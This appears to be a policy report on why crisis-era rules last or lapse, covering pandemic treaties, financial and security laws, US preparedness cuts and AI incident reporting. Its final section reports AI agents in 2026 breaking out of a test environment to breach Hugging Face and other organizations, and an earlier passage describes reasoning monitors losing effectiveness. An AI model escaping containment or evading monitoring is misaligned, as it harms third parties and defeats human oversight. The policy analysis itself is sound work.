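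The opposing view is that stronger terms would have driven more states away. Eleven governments abstained on a text that expressly denies WHO any power to impose lockdowns or vaccination. If the agreement had included inspections or fines, some of them might have voted against it, and others might have voted for it and never ratified. Helfer's argument supports this view, since an easy exit can persuade a doubtful government to join.

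The American case doesn't help us choose between them. Trump's complaints were about WHO's conduct during COVID-19, its cost to the United States and China's influence, so softer terms on pandemics would probably not have kept the country in, and penalties would have given him another grievance. In October 2026 his government voted against even a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics. Only Israel and Argentina joined it in voting no, while 153 countries voted in favor (The Rio Times' *Argentina Among 3 to Reject UN Pandemic Declaration* (2026)).

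For other states, a benefit that only members receive looks more promising than a penalty, but disease control has few such benefits. Cutting a country off from outbreak warnings makes its neighbours less safe too. Vaccines and samples are among the few things members could reserve for each other, which helps explain why the annex matters so much and is taking so long.

### When disasters have produced treaties

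The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident is one very good precedent for the hope that a warning shot will bring governments together on AI. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and exactly five months later governments adopted two conventions. One requires them to notify others of accidents that might spread radiation across borders, the other covers emergency assistance, and both are still in force.

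Several things made this possible. Fallout had crossed Europe, and nobody could seriously dispute its source. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, with the Soviet Union and the Western powers as members, and negotiators could start from the voluntary guidelines it had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. No treaty followed the accident at Three Mile Island seven years earlier, which had released little radiation and harmed no other country. After Fukushima in 2011, an accident with the same severity rating as Chernobyl, governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

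The ozone treaty also depended on earlier work. Scientists had warned of the danger in 1974, and governments were already negotiating when researchers reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. Manufacturers were developing substitutes, so a ban threatened them less than before.

Epidemics have a weaker record. SARS led governments to rewrite the health regulations in 2005, but the West African Ebola epidemic produced no new treaty, and COVID-19 has produced one that is not yet open for signature. WHO existed throughout, but that was not enough when governments disagreed about the origin of COVID-19 and competed for vaccines. These few famous cases cannot show which condition matters most. Still, an AI incident would probably resemble COVID-19 more than Chernobyl. Its cause might stay in dispute for months, the main powers are rivals in the technology, and no international body for AI has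 the atomic agency's combination of technical staff and broad membership.

### Crisis tools that need no new treaty

Chatham House, a London research institute, proposes that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements before a crisis. These would settle the scope, main duties and methods of enforcement but leave some parts adjustable to fit the event. The model is the 2016 Montreal Protocol amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. A full draft of it existed years before governments were ready to agree.

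International bodies would also prepare tools they could use on their own authority. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. The UN's digital technology office could write a procedure for incidents that cross borders. Allied countries' AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, could form joint response teams. Agreed "red lines" would activate these tools. The escalation criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested could serve as a first draft of those red lines.

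WHO's director-general can declare an international health emergency after hearing expert advice, without a vote of member states. He did so for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, but many governments took little action until March. Powers agreed in advance can make it possible to warn governments quickly, but governments are free to ignore the warning.

WHO's arrangement for influenza goes further. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it didn't expect to be able to afford the vaccines that companies made from them. Four years later the World Health Assembly adopted a framework by resolution, so states had no treaty to ratify. Manufacturers that receive samples sign contracts promising WHO part of their vaccines or other products in a pandemic, and the industry contributes $28 million a year. Because the contracts are between WHO and the companies, they don't end when a company's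 home government leaves WHO, although that government could still block exports in an emergency.

A similar contract could suit AI, since companies hold most of the information governments would need in a crisis. A developer might promise to report certain incidents to several safety institutes at once, in return for early warnings about attacks on its rivals. But WHO had samples that vaccine makers needed, while the safety institutes have little that AI companies need.

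## The risk of locking in mistaken rules

Anything that protects a good reform from later legislatures can also protect a bad one. Several legal scholars argue that laws passed soon after a disaster are especially likely to contain mistakes, because legislators write them before anyone understands what happened. Others reply that such laws often work, and that waiting would usually have meant no law at all. Research hasn't settled whether crisis laws are worse than ordinary ones, but some emergency rules have clearly stayed in force after the reasons for them weakened. AI rules could become outdated even faster, because a test of AI systems can become useless in little more than a year.

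### How mistakes get into the law

Critics call financial laws passed after a crash "bubble laws", as *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) recounts. The best-known critic, the Yale law professor Roberta Romano, argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that legislators who want to be re-elected cannot wait for a full explanation, so they take existing proposals, many of them meant for other problems. One of her examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. The act required independent audit committees and restricted what else auditors could sell to their clients. Advocates had promoted such ideas for some time, and Romano found little research showing that they prevented bad audits.

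Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act before the official inquiry into the 2008 crash had finished. The Regulatory Review's *Dodd-Frank’s Regulatory Morass* cites an account by Robert Kaiser, who followed the bill's progress. In Kaiser's account, Representative Barney Frank thought an inquiry would be a "distraction" and accepted one only after making sure Congress could pass the law before it finished. The act also made companies disclose their use of certain minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where mining funded armed groups. Fortune's *What Dodd-Frank left unfinished in financial reform* (2015) complains that this provision "had nothing to do with the financial crisis".

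Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how an "availability cascade" can raise public alarm beyond what the evidence supports. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example. Those who know little also rely on what others seem to believe, and those with doubts keep quiet for fear of looking callous, so each expression of alarm makes the next more believable. Kuran and Sunstein add that the resulting policy can stay in place after scientists discredit the original fear, because anyone who objects becomes unpopular and is unlikely to change much alone.

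One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is the crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, which killed all 230 people on board. Many Americans suspected a bomb or a missile. President Clinton's commission proposed new security measures 45 days after it was created, at an estimated direct cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein feared that these measures would cause deaths by making some travellers drive instead of fly. In 2000 investigators concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault.

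Elaine Kamarck could still be right that the commission made flying safer, since it dealt with accidents as well as terrorism. But its security measures targeted bombs in luggage. On 11 September 2001, the airlines picked out about half of the hijackers for extra screening, which covered their checked bags but not what they carried on board.

Mistaken rules can be hard to remove. Romano notes that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from a costly audit rule in Sarbanes-Oxley. Firms that have already paid to comply may not want repeal, because the cost keeps out new competitors. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of the bank Goldman Sachs, said in 2015 that regulation could act as "a bit of a moat around our business". Eric Patashnik counts this kind of investment among the reasons reforms last, and it protects a rule whether or not the rule works.

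### Are crisis laws worse than other laws?

In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, Romano (2024) examined 25 important US banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. She classified ten of them as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during one of three banking crises or within two years after the crisis ended. Her statistical model implies that the odds of Congress passing an important banking law in a given year were about 3.9 times as high in these periods as in other years. The crisis-driven laws were also more complex and led to more regulation, although one of the three crises had much less effect than the others.

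These results show that crises produce more regulation, but not that the regulation was mistaken. Romano accepts this, since a complicated rule may be worth the burden if it makes crises rarer.

The Banking Act of 1933, one of the ten crisis laws, shows why the amount of regulation is a poor guide to its quality. The act separated ordinary banking from investment banking, and Romano criticizes Congress for taking until 1999 to undo this. But it also created federal deposit insurance. About 4,000 banks failed in 1933, and only nine insured banks failed in 1934, although the government had by then closed many of the weakest. Deposit insurance was also a recycled proposal, since members of Congress had introduced about 150 bills for it since 1886.

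The record of Sarbanes-Oxley is less clear. In 2014, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the act. They found that companies' financial reports seemed to have improved and that the costs of complying had fallen, but they couldn't tell whether the act had caused the improvement or whether its benefits exceeded its costs.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks that without a crisis there would often be no reform. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he argues that investors are too scattered to defeat the financial industry in normal times, but a crisis gives political entrepreneurs a reason to organize them. Once the crisis passes, the industry regains its influence, regulators enforce the reform law less firmly, and Congress weakens it. Coffee says that the flaws in reform laws usually disappear quickly then. He worries more about losing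 the law's protection against systemic risk, the danger that one failure will bring down the whole financial system.

In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced Dodd-Frank's stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve mainly blamed the bank's managers, but also the looser rules and its own weak supervision. That fits Coffee's account, but Sarbanes-Oxley took eight years to amend, which doesn't fit his claim that flaws disappear quickly. Mistaken rules may last longer when they hurt scattered consumers or new competitors than when they hurt organized firms.

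Drafting in advance reduces these errors only if the drafters also work out how the new rules fit existing law. Britain had planned changes to its insolvency law before COVID-19 and passed them in June 2020. *Mid-Crisis Restructuring Law Reform in the United Kingdom* finds that the act departed from the plan in undesirable ways, and that the rush left no time to fit the plan to existing law.

### Taking off shoes at the airport

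In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. Airport metal detectors could not find explosives, so checking shoes separately was a reasonable response. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) made all passengers take their shoes off from 2006, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). It later exempted young children, people over 75 and travellers it had vetted in advance. Everyone else had to remove their shoes for 19 years, although no later attacker is known to have tried the same method on a US flight. The lack of known attempts could mean that the threat had passed or that the rule was deterring attackers.

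The Department of Homeland Security ended the shoe-removal rule on 8 July 2025. Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) quotes the department's secretary, Kristi Noem, as saying that screening technology had "changed dramatically". She also said a pilot programme had shown that the equipment was good enough. But the department's inspector general then ran covert tests and found that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that investigators asked whether the popular change had been made before the technology was ready.

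The inspector general's report was classified. The inspector general sent Noem an urgent warning, but according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026), Senator Tammy Duckworth said in April 2026 that the department had taken no corrective action. She demanded an immediate end to the new shoes-on policy. Passengers could not tell whether the old shoes-off rule had been unnecessary for years or was still needed when it ended, because officials had kept the best evidence secret.

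The TSA has also kept a rule that it considered outdated. In March 2013 it planned to allow small pocket knives on board, because reinforced cockpit doors had made knives much less useful to hijackers. Flight attendants, who are not protected by those doors, campaigned against the change, and the agency abandoned the plan three months later.

### Expelling migrants under a health order

On 20 March 2020, CDC issued an order, known as Title 42, that allowed border officials to expel migrants without hearing their asylum claims. It relied on a 1944 public health law. There was no vaccine, tests were scarce, and CDC argued that the virus could spread quickly in crowded border stations. But the virus was already spreading widely inside the United States. In October, the Associated Press reported that CDC experts had refused to support the order and that the White House had then insisted on it.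 Some White House officials had looked for a health reason to restrict migration before the pandemic began.

The first order lasted 30 days, and later versions required CDC to review regularly whether it was still needed. On 1 April 2022 the agency concluded that vaccines, tests and treatments had made the order unnecessary, and said it would end on 23 May. A group of mostly Republican-led states sued. Three days before the end date, a federal judge in Louisiana ruled that CDC should have invited public comment first. In November another judge struck down the order itself, but the Supreme Court kept it in force while considering whether the states could join that case.

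By then, the dispute was mainly about migration. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in his dissent that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis". Title 42 ended with the federal COVID-19 emergency on 11 May 2023, more than 13 months after CDC had found it unnecessary. Officials had used it to expel people about 2.8 million times.

The scheduled review had worked in that CDC reached a conclusion and acted on it. But Title 42 had gained supporters who wanted it for reasons other than public health. And because CDC had issued the order without inviting public comment, the Louisiana ruling made it harder to end than to start. The order became entrenched without a vote in Congress to keep it.

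### How quickly AI tests age

Legislators who want a clear AI rule may write a particular test into it, which could lock in a poor measure. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that there is not yet a rigorous science of evaluating AI. They recommend that any legal threshold come with a way to change the number and, if necessary, replace the measure. They also argue that early choices about technology and policy have lasting effects, which is a reason not to wait for perfect evidence.

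FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, shows how soon a measure might need replacing. Suppose a law passed at its launch in July 2025 had required extra safeguards for any model that solved half the problems. At the time, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A saturated test can no longer distinguish between the strongest models, so within 14 months the law would have gone from covering no models to relying on a test that couldn't rank the strongest ones it covered.

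The original test also contained mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) introduced a corrected set after a review addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A statute that named the first version would have required regulators to keep using it.

A second possible safeguard is to scan the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. Developers look for signs that a model is planning to deceive them or break its instructions. Researchers from several AI companies warned in July 2025 that changes in training could stop this method from working, and in 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. If a law had required companies to scan the reasoning, they could have kept complying while catching less and less. Regulators would also have found the problem hard to notice, because a scan that finds nothing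 could mean either that the model is behaving well or that the scan no longer works, whereas near-perfect scores on a mathematics test show that the test is too easy.

### Four ways to correct a rule later

All four remedies in the table are meant to keep a rule from becoming outdated as circumstances change, but each also creates a new way for the rule to weaken.

| Remedy | What happens if nobody acts | Decay route it reopens |
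|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Expiry |
| Scheduled expert review | The old rule stays in force | Postponement |
| Delegated updating | The old rule stays in force | Non-execution |
| Fixed duty, open method | The duty stays, and companies choose how to meet it | Loss of staff |

Romano wants crisis laws to include sunset clauses and powers to grant exemptions and run small experiments. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) describes the aim as reviewing a law once the urgency has passed. Coffee argues that by then the public has stopped watching and the industry has recovered its influence. Even without a strong opponent, supporters can miss the deadline to renew a law, as they did with PAHPA.

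An end date doesn't guarantee a serious review either. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit and a vote every six months, but members of Parliament had to keep or reject the temporary powers as a whole. In September 2020, they voted 330 to 24 to keep them. *Parliament, the Pandemic, and Constitutional Principle in the United Kingdom* observes that governments sometimes offer such clauses as concessions, with no realistic prospect of changing anything. End dates still suit severe emergency powers better than basic safety duties, because letting a safety duty lapse by accident could do more harm.

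Some laws instead require a later evaluation but don't set an expiry date for the rule. *The impact of ex-post legislative evaluations* contrasts these systematic reviews with those that governments order case by case. Under US air quality law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. A limit stays in force until the EPA replaces it, so a late review doesn't remove the protection.

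Scheduled reviews can still leave protection far too weak. EPA set its limit for lead in 1978 and did not tighten it until 2008, when it was under a court order to finish its review and cut the limit to one-tenth of the old one. A new administration can also replace the experts, as EPA did when it dismissed the entire committee in 2021 and again in 2025. For AI, even a five-year review completed on time would be too slow, since the FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark went from nearly impossible to saturated in less than 15 months.

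Delegated updating lets an agency change a number or a test without a new law, as the European Commission can with its compute threshold. But the agency may take years to act, or never act at all. Romano suspects that legislators delegate partly so that they can blame the agency if a policy fails. Dodd-Frank required about 400 new rules, and it expressly authorized a rule to help shareholders nominate company directors. Regulators had worked on that idea for more than a decade, but a court struck the rule down in 2011 because the regulators had not properly assessed its costs.

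Since 2024, US courts have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A law on AI would therefore need to explicitly allow the agency to replace a test, not only adjust the passing score. The same power would let a president who opposed the law loosen its requirements without a vote in Congress.

A law can set a duty and leave the method open, without naming a test. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". That duty is still in force, and Parliament has not had to rewrite it for each new machine.

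New Zealand's experience was much worse. A 1991 law replaced detailed building rules with broad requirements, such as keeping water out, and let builders choose how to meet them. Many used untreated timber behind cladding that trapped moisture, and inspectors approved it. Tens of thousands of homes leaked, and in 2009 consultants estimated the total cost at NZ$11.3 billion. The requirement to keep water out never became outdated, but too few inspectors could tell whether a new design met it. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it could not hire people able to judge companies' own tests.

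## Which mechanisms would have preserved pandemic preparedness

American governments have given up much of their pandemic preparedness, some before COVID-19 and much since. California stopped paying for an emergency medical stockpile, staff left the White House pandemic office, and the federal health department cancelled grants and vaccine projects. An automatic rule or money set aside in advance might have saved some of what was lost through neglect. When officials wanted to end a programme, the usual mechanisms would at most have slowed them, although lawsuits sometimes stopped them.

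One rough way to tell neglect from deliberate policy is to ask whether the people in charge would have ended the programme even if it had cost nothing.

| Loss | When | Who decided | Decay route | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's mobile hospitals and stockpile | 2011 | Governor and legislature | Defunding | Neglect |
| Value of preparedness grants to states and hospitals | Since 2002–03 | Congress | Defunding | Neglect |
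| White House pandemic office | First half of 2025 | White House | Loss of staff | Mostly policy |
| CDC grants to health departments | March 2025 | Health department | Non-execution | Policy |
| mRNA vaccine projects | May and August 2025 | Health department | Non-execution | Policy |
| Vaccine advisers and CDC director | June and August 2025 | Health secretary and White House | Loss of staff | Policy |
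| State health officers' powers | Mostly 2021 | State legislatures | Partial repeal | Policy |

### Losses through neglect

In 2006 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals for California for $18.3 million, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. The state also planned a stockpile of 50 million N95 masks, 2,400 portable ventilators and kits for 21,000 extra beds, CalMatters reports. His successor, Jerry Brown, took office in 2011 with a $26 billion deficit. Brown and lawmakers cut the $1.7 million that refreshed the hospitals' supplies and kept workers ready to set them up, according to The Sacramento Bee's *CA's mobile hospitals losing funding, time* (2012), though this saved less than 0.01% of the deficit.

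California also stopped maintaining the stockpile. According to the Hoover Institution, some of it went to the National Guard and local agencies, much of the rest disappeared from the records, and the masks expired. The institution asks why the state did not rebuild the stockpile once its revenue had recovered. Fox and Hounds Daily's *Brown's Decision on Funding Medical Supplies Understandable at the Time, Not Later* likewise defends the original cut but not the failure to restore the funding later, noting that the 2011 budget also cut schools, universities and health care for the poor.

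The shortage of ventilators may have mattered less than it seems. On 6 April 2020 California lent 500 state-owned ventilators to the national stockpile for use in states such as New York (Office of the Governor of California's *California to Send 500 State-Owned Ventilators to the National Stockpile* (2020)). Masks were scarcer, but N95 masks typically last about five years, so the state would have had to replace all 50 million at least once before COVID-19. Replacing them would have cost far more than storing them.

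Federal preparedness grants shrank more gradually. A press release on PR Newswire puts CDC's preparedness funding in 2022 at just over a fifth below its 2002 level, or about half after inflation. The budget line for hospital preparedness fell from $515 million in 2003 to $305 million in 2024, a loss of nearly two-thirds in real terms, according to Trust for America's Health (2024), a group that campaigns for public health funding. Prices rose by roughly 70% over those years, so the remaining share is:

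(305 ÷ 515) × (1 ÷ 1.7) ≈ 0.59 × 0.59 ≈ 0.35

Inflation therefore reduced the grants' value about as much as Congress's cuts did. Congress had to vote for the cuts, but inflation reduced the grants' value even in years when Congress left the dollar amounts unchanged.

Congress also funded some capacity with one-time money. In 2021 it gave CDC's programme for genetic sequencing of pathogens more than $1.7 billion, compared with a regular budget of $40 million a year. The bipartisan 2023 deal to raise the federal debt limit took back unspent COVID-19 money, including about $430 million for tracking how diseases change, according to Trust for America's Health.

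### Losses through deliberate policy

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022, and the Biden administration opened it the following July (American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023)). It was meant to be a permanent part of the president's staff, according to MeriTalk. TIME reported that the office had 18 employees in January 2025, more than half of whom were about to leave with Biden. A former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that the Trump administration inherited six employees, all of whom had left by the end of June.

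The office stayed empty for about a year. In July 2026, with a large Ebola outbreak under way in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a health department official, to run the office. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* found that she was its only employee. The White House says three of its policy councils handle preparedness together. This loss is the hardest to classify, because the office cost too little for savings to explain why it emptied, but the administration never announced that it wanted to close the office.

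The cancellation of nearly 700 CDC grants for COVID-19 in March 2025 was deliberate. *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) reports that about $8.9 billion of the $11.4 billion involved came through a single programme for disease surveillance and laboratories. Columbus, Ohio, laid off 11 people who investigated outbreaks in places such as schools and nursing homes.

HHS, the federal health department, next cut funding for mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of a virus and which manufacturers can redesign quickly for a new one. In May it revoked a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, as The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* reports. On 5 August it announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, some of which were proposals that had not yet received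 a contract. BARDA let a few late-stage contracts finish, but HHS told its investment partner to stop buying shares in mRNA companies.

Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, told AJMC (2025) that the decision was "just wrong". Protection against catching COVID-19 fades within months, but the vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and death. Kennedy's argument also leaves out how quickly the vaccines can be developed, which is the main reason to keep the technology ready for an unknown virus.

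Kennedy had already dismissed all 17 members of CDC's vaccine advisory committee on 9 June, saying that only a clean sweep would restore public confidence. On 27 August the White House dismissed CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after the Senate had confirmed her. She said Kennedy had pressed her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance and to dismiss senior scientists. He disputed her account.

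State legislatures began limiting health officers' powers during the pandemic. By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 states with laws that permanently weakened public health authority. In Ohio, legislators overrode Governor Mike DeWine's veto and gave themselves the power to cancel health orders. Pennsylvania voters limited a governor's emergency declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

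### Testing six mechanisms

The next table shows how adding one mechanism to each programme before the loss might have changed the outcome, assuming the officials involved kept the same aims. "Prevented" means the loss probably would not have happened or lasted, and "delayed" means it would have come later or been smaller. The trigger differs by case, and the reporting duty includes publishing reasons before a large cut.

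| Loss | Reserve fund | Removal protection | Trigger | Permanent authority | Broader party support | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's stockpile | Delayed | No effect | Prevented | No effect | No effect | Unclear |
| Value of preparedness grants | Delayed | No effect | Delayed | No effect | No effect | Unclear |
| White House office | No effect | No effect | Unclear | No effect | No effect | No effect |
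| Cancelled CDC grants | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Unclear | Delayed |
| mRNA projects | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delayed |
| Advisers and director | No effect | Delayed | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Health officers' powers | No effect | No effect | Unclear | No effect | Unclear | No effect |

**California.** A fund holding ten years of upkeep for the hospitals would have needed about $17 million, almost as much as the hospitals cost. Lawmakers facing a $26 billion deficit would have been tempted to take it. A rule that restored the upkeep once revenue recovered would have been harder to ignore, because legislators would have had to vote in a good year to stop a tiny payment. California already used similar rules to cut spending. Its 2011 budget provided for automatic cuts if revenue fell short, and about $1 billion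 in cuts followed that December. This is the only "prevented" rating in the table, and it assumes that the state would have kept the equipment in the meantime and paid to replace the masks.

**Preparedness grants.** If Congress had indexed hospital preparedness funding to inflation and never cut it, the funding would have reached about $875 million in 2024. If Congress had still made the same percentage cuts, indexing would have limited the real loss to about 41%. Guaranteed funding might have done no better, since Congress repeatedly cut the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which was also guaranteed. Outside reports haven't stopped the decline either, though none required Congress to respond.

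Permanent authority and votes from both parties did not keep the White House pandemic office staffed, although the law let the White House revive it without returning to Congress. Protecting an official from removal cannot help when nobody holds the job. Congress could have named a career official to take over automatically after the job had been vacant for, say, 60 days, but a president who didn't want the advice could have ignored that person.

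The health department said in June 2025 that, without dismissing the vaccine committee's members, the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. Protected terms might have delayed the change by more than two years. After Trump v. Slaughter, it is uncertain whether a court would enforce such terms, because the committee is advisory but its recommendations affect which vaccines insurers must cover. A court would probably not enforce similar protection for the CDC director, who runs an executive agency. The 2022 act that created the White House office also required Senate confirmation for the CDC director, and Monarez was the first director to go through it.

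**mRNA vaccines.** Kennedy cancelled mRNA vaccine projects even though Trump's own Operation Warp Speed had paid for the first mRNA vaccines. A duty to publish the scientific review and wait for comments would have given critics time to respond to it, but Kennedy could still have cancelled the projects afterwards.

Most of the health officers' powers that legislatures restricted were permanent. Clear limits from the start might have reduced resentment of them. Germany's emergency brake had such limits, but German politics differed in so many other ways that the comparison is inconclusive.

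The column for permanent authority would look different if the table included PAHPA, whose lapsed powers needed only the removal of an end date.

### What the courts restored

The cancelled grants are close to a natural experiment on whether suing preserves funding. About two dozen states, nearly all with Democratic leaders, sued over the cancellations on 1 April 2025. A judge Trump appointed in 2019 ruled for them, according to Courthouse News Service's *Trump-appointed judge blocks $11 billion in cuts to public health funding* (2025). By July, nearly 80% of the cancelled grants in Democratic-leaning states were back, compared with fewer than 5% in Republican-leaning ones, according to KFF Health News' *Blue States That Sued Kept Most CDC Grants*. Colorado sued and kept 10 of its 11 grants, while five nearby states that did not sue lost a combined 55 and recovered none.

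The analysis doesn't measure the dollar value of the grants it counts, and it groups states by politics rather than by whether they sued. But the cancellations at first hit both groups about equally, so the lawsuits are the obvious explanation for the gap.

Republican-led states had as much reason to want the money. Ohio's health department lost $250 million in grants that had helped upgrade its disease reporting and laboratories, but the state's Republican leaders did not sue. This counts against the theory that beneficiaries defend a programme. The health departments knew what they had lost, but elected officials of the president's party decided whether to sue. Giving cities and counties their own right to sue would reduce this obstacle.

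Columbus did sue, along with three other Democratic-led cities and counties in Republican-led states, and won in June. It was still waiting for the money in mid-August and did not plan to rehire, because the grant would end in December anyway.

Court protection may also be temporary. The government argued that the states had contract claims, which belong in a special court that mainly awards money afterwards. It dropped its appeal in July 2025, but the case was still open a year later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Colorado v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. In March 2026 another judge blocked further cuts to public health grants in California, Colorado, Illinois and Minnesota, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Halts Cuts to Public Health Grants, Cites Blue State Risks* (2026).

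### Limits of the comparison

These verdicts are judgements about what would have happened, and seven losses are too few to test them. Four of the seven came from one administration within eight months, so they are closer to one case than to four. A mechanism would also have changed how people behaved. Opponents might have attacked a protected fund earlier, or supporters might have stopped watching it.

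Some preparedness funding survived. For 2026, the administration proposed cutting CDC's budget by about half. McKillop and colleagues report that Congress refused and provided $735 million for state preparedness grants and $307 million for hospital readiness. Both programs depend on yearly votes, supposedly the weakest kind of funding. They probably survived partly because the money goes to every state. Healthbeat (2025) found that both Republican-led and Democratic-led states rely on the hospital grants.

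But CDC lost staff even as Congress protected its money. By May 2026 its workforce was about 3,600 people, or roughly 28%, smaller than in September 2024 (Trust for America's Health, *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System*, 2026). None of the six mechanisms deals directly with staff losses, although the 2026 spending law's requirement to keep enough staff is an attempt to do so. The administration has asked for another cut in 2027, which Trust for America's Health puts at 31% after allowing for programmes that would move to other agencies.

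Even a programme that survived might not have saved lives. If California had kept its mobile hospitals, they might have stood empty in 2020 for lack of nurses, as many temporary hospitals did elsewhere.

### Cuts that may have been right

Some of these losses may have been reasonable corrections. Joe Grogan, who directed domestic policy in Trump's first White House, told KFF Health News that states "are not entitled" to money Congress provided for an emergency that has ended. He said he could not see why anyone would object to returning unspent COVID-19 funds.

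Grogan has a good case on grants for COVID-19 vaccination campaigns, but a weaker one on laboratories and reporting systems, which states also used against measles and flu. According to the states' lawsuit, the department cancelled the grants without notice or individual review, so it had no careful way to tell useful projects from finished ones. In Jackson County, Ohio, a grant for community health workers ended five months early and left the local health department half a million dollars short.

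Legislators who limited health officers' powers also had a democratic argument, since unelected officials had closed schools and businesses for months under laws written mostly for shorter emergencies. Requiring a legislative vote after a few weeks is a reasonable check. Banning a measure altogether is harder to defend, because nobody knows what the next disease will require.

The White House has called the hospital preparedness grants wasteful, and a February 2026 GAO report gives that complaint some support. CDC and the preparedness agency ASPR managed the state and hospital grants jointly from 2012 to 2018 but now have no formal way to coordinate them, and some recipients said better coordination could reduce inefficiency. States must complete 34 activities for one programme, and they or their local hospital coalitions must complete 29 for the other. GAO recommended coordinating the two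 programmes and measuring what they achieve, not ending either.

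## Building AI incident rules that last

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires US companies to tell the government when one of their AI systems escapes control. California, New York and the European Union have written incident rules, and members of Congress have proposed more than half a dozen bills since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Together, the bills contain most of what lasting rules need, though none does alone. A duty to report incidents to several governments would probably survive a change of administration. A president could more easily neglect or misuse an investigations board or a power to shut models down.

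### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents, which perform long tasks with little supervision, broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model OpenAI had not yet released, and that they reached test solutions in Hugging Face's database. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

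The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day. At the end of the month, the Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had admitted its models breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. OpenAI's agents also got into a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

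Nobody died in these breaches, but they exposed a gap in oversight. The companies largely investigated themselves, and OpenAI took a week to recognize its own agents' work. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that agents now act too fast for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch others. He asked for more public reporting of incidents, and several senators agreed (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

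### Rules already in place

| Rule | Reporting duty | Funding | Enforcer | Likeliest decay route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State budget | State attorney general | Repeal in effect, if a federal law overrides it |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Charges on regulated companies | Attorney general and the state's financial regulator | Repeal in effect, if a federal law overrides it |
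| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | EU budget | European Commission | Non-execution |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually within 15 days | National budgets | National regulators | Postponement |
| White House accord of September 2026 | None that anyone can enforce | Companies | None | Withdrawal |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | Yearly appropriation | None | Defunding or loss of staff |

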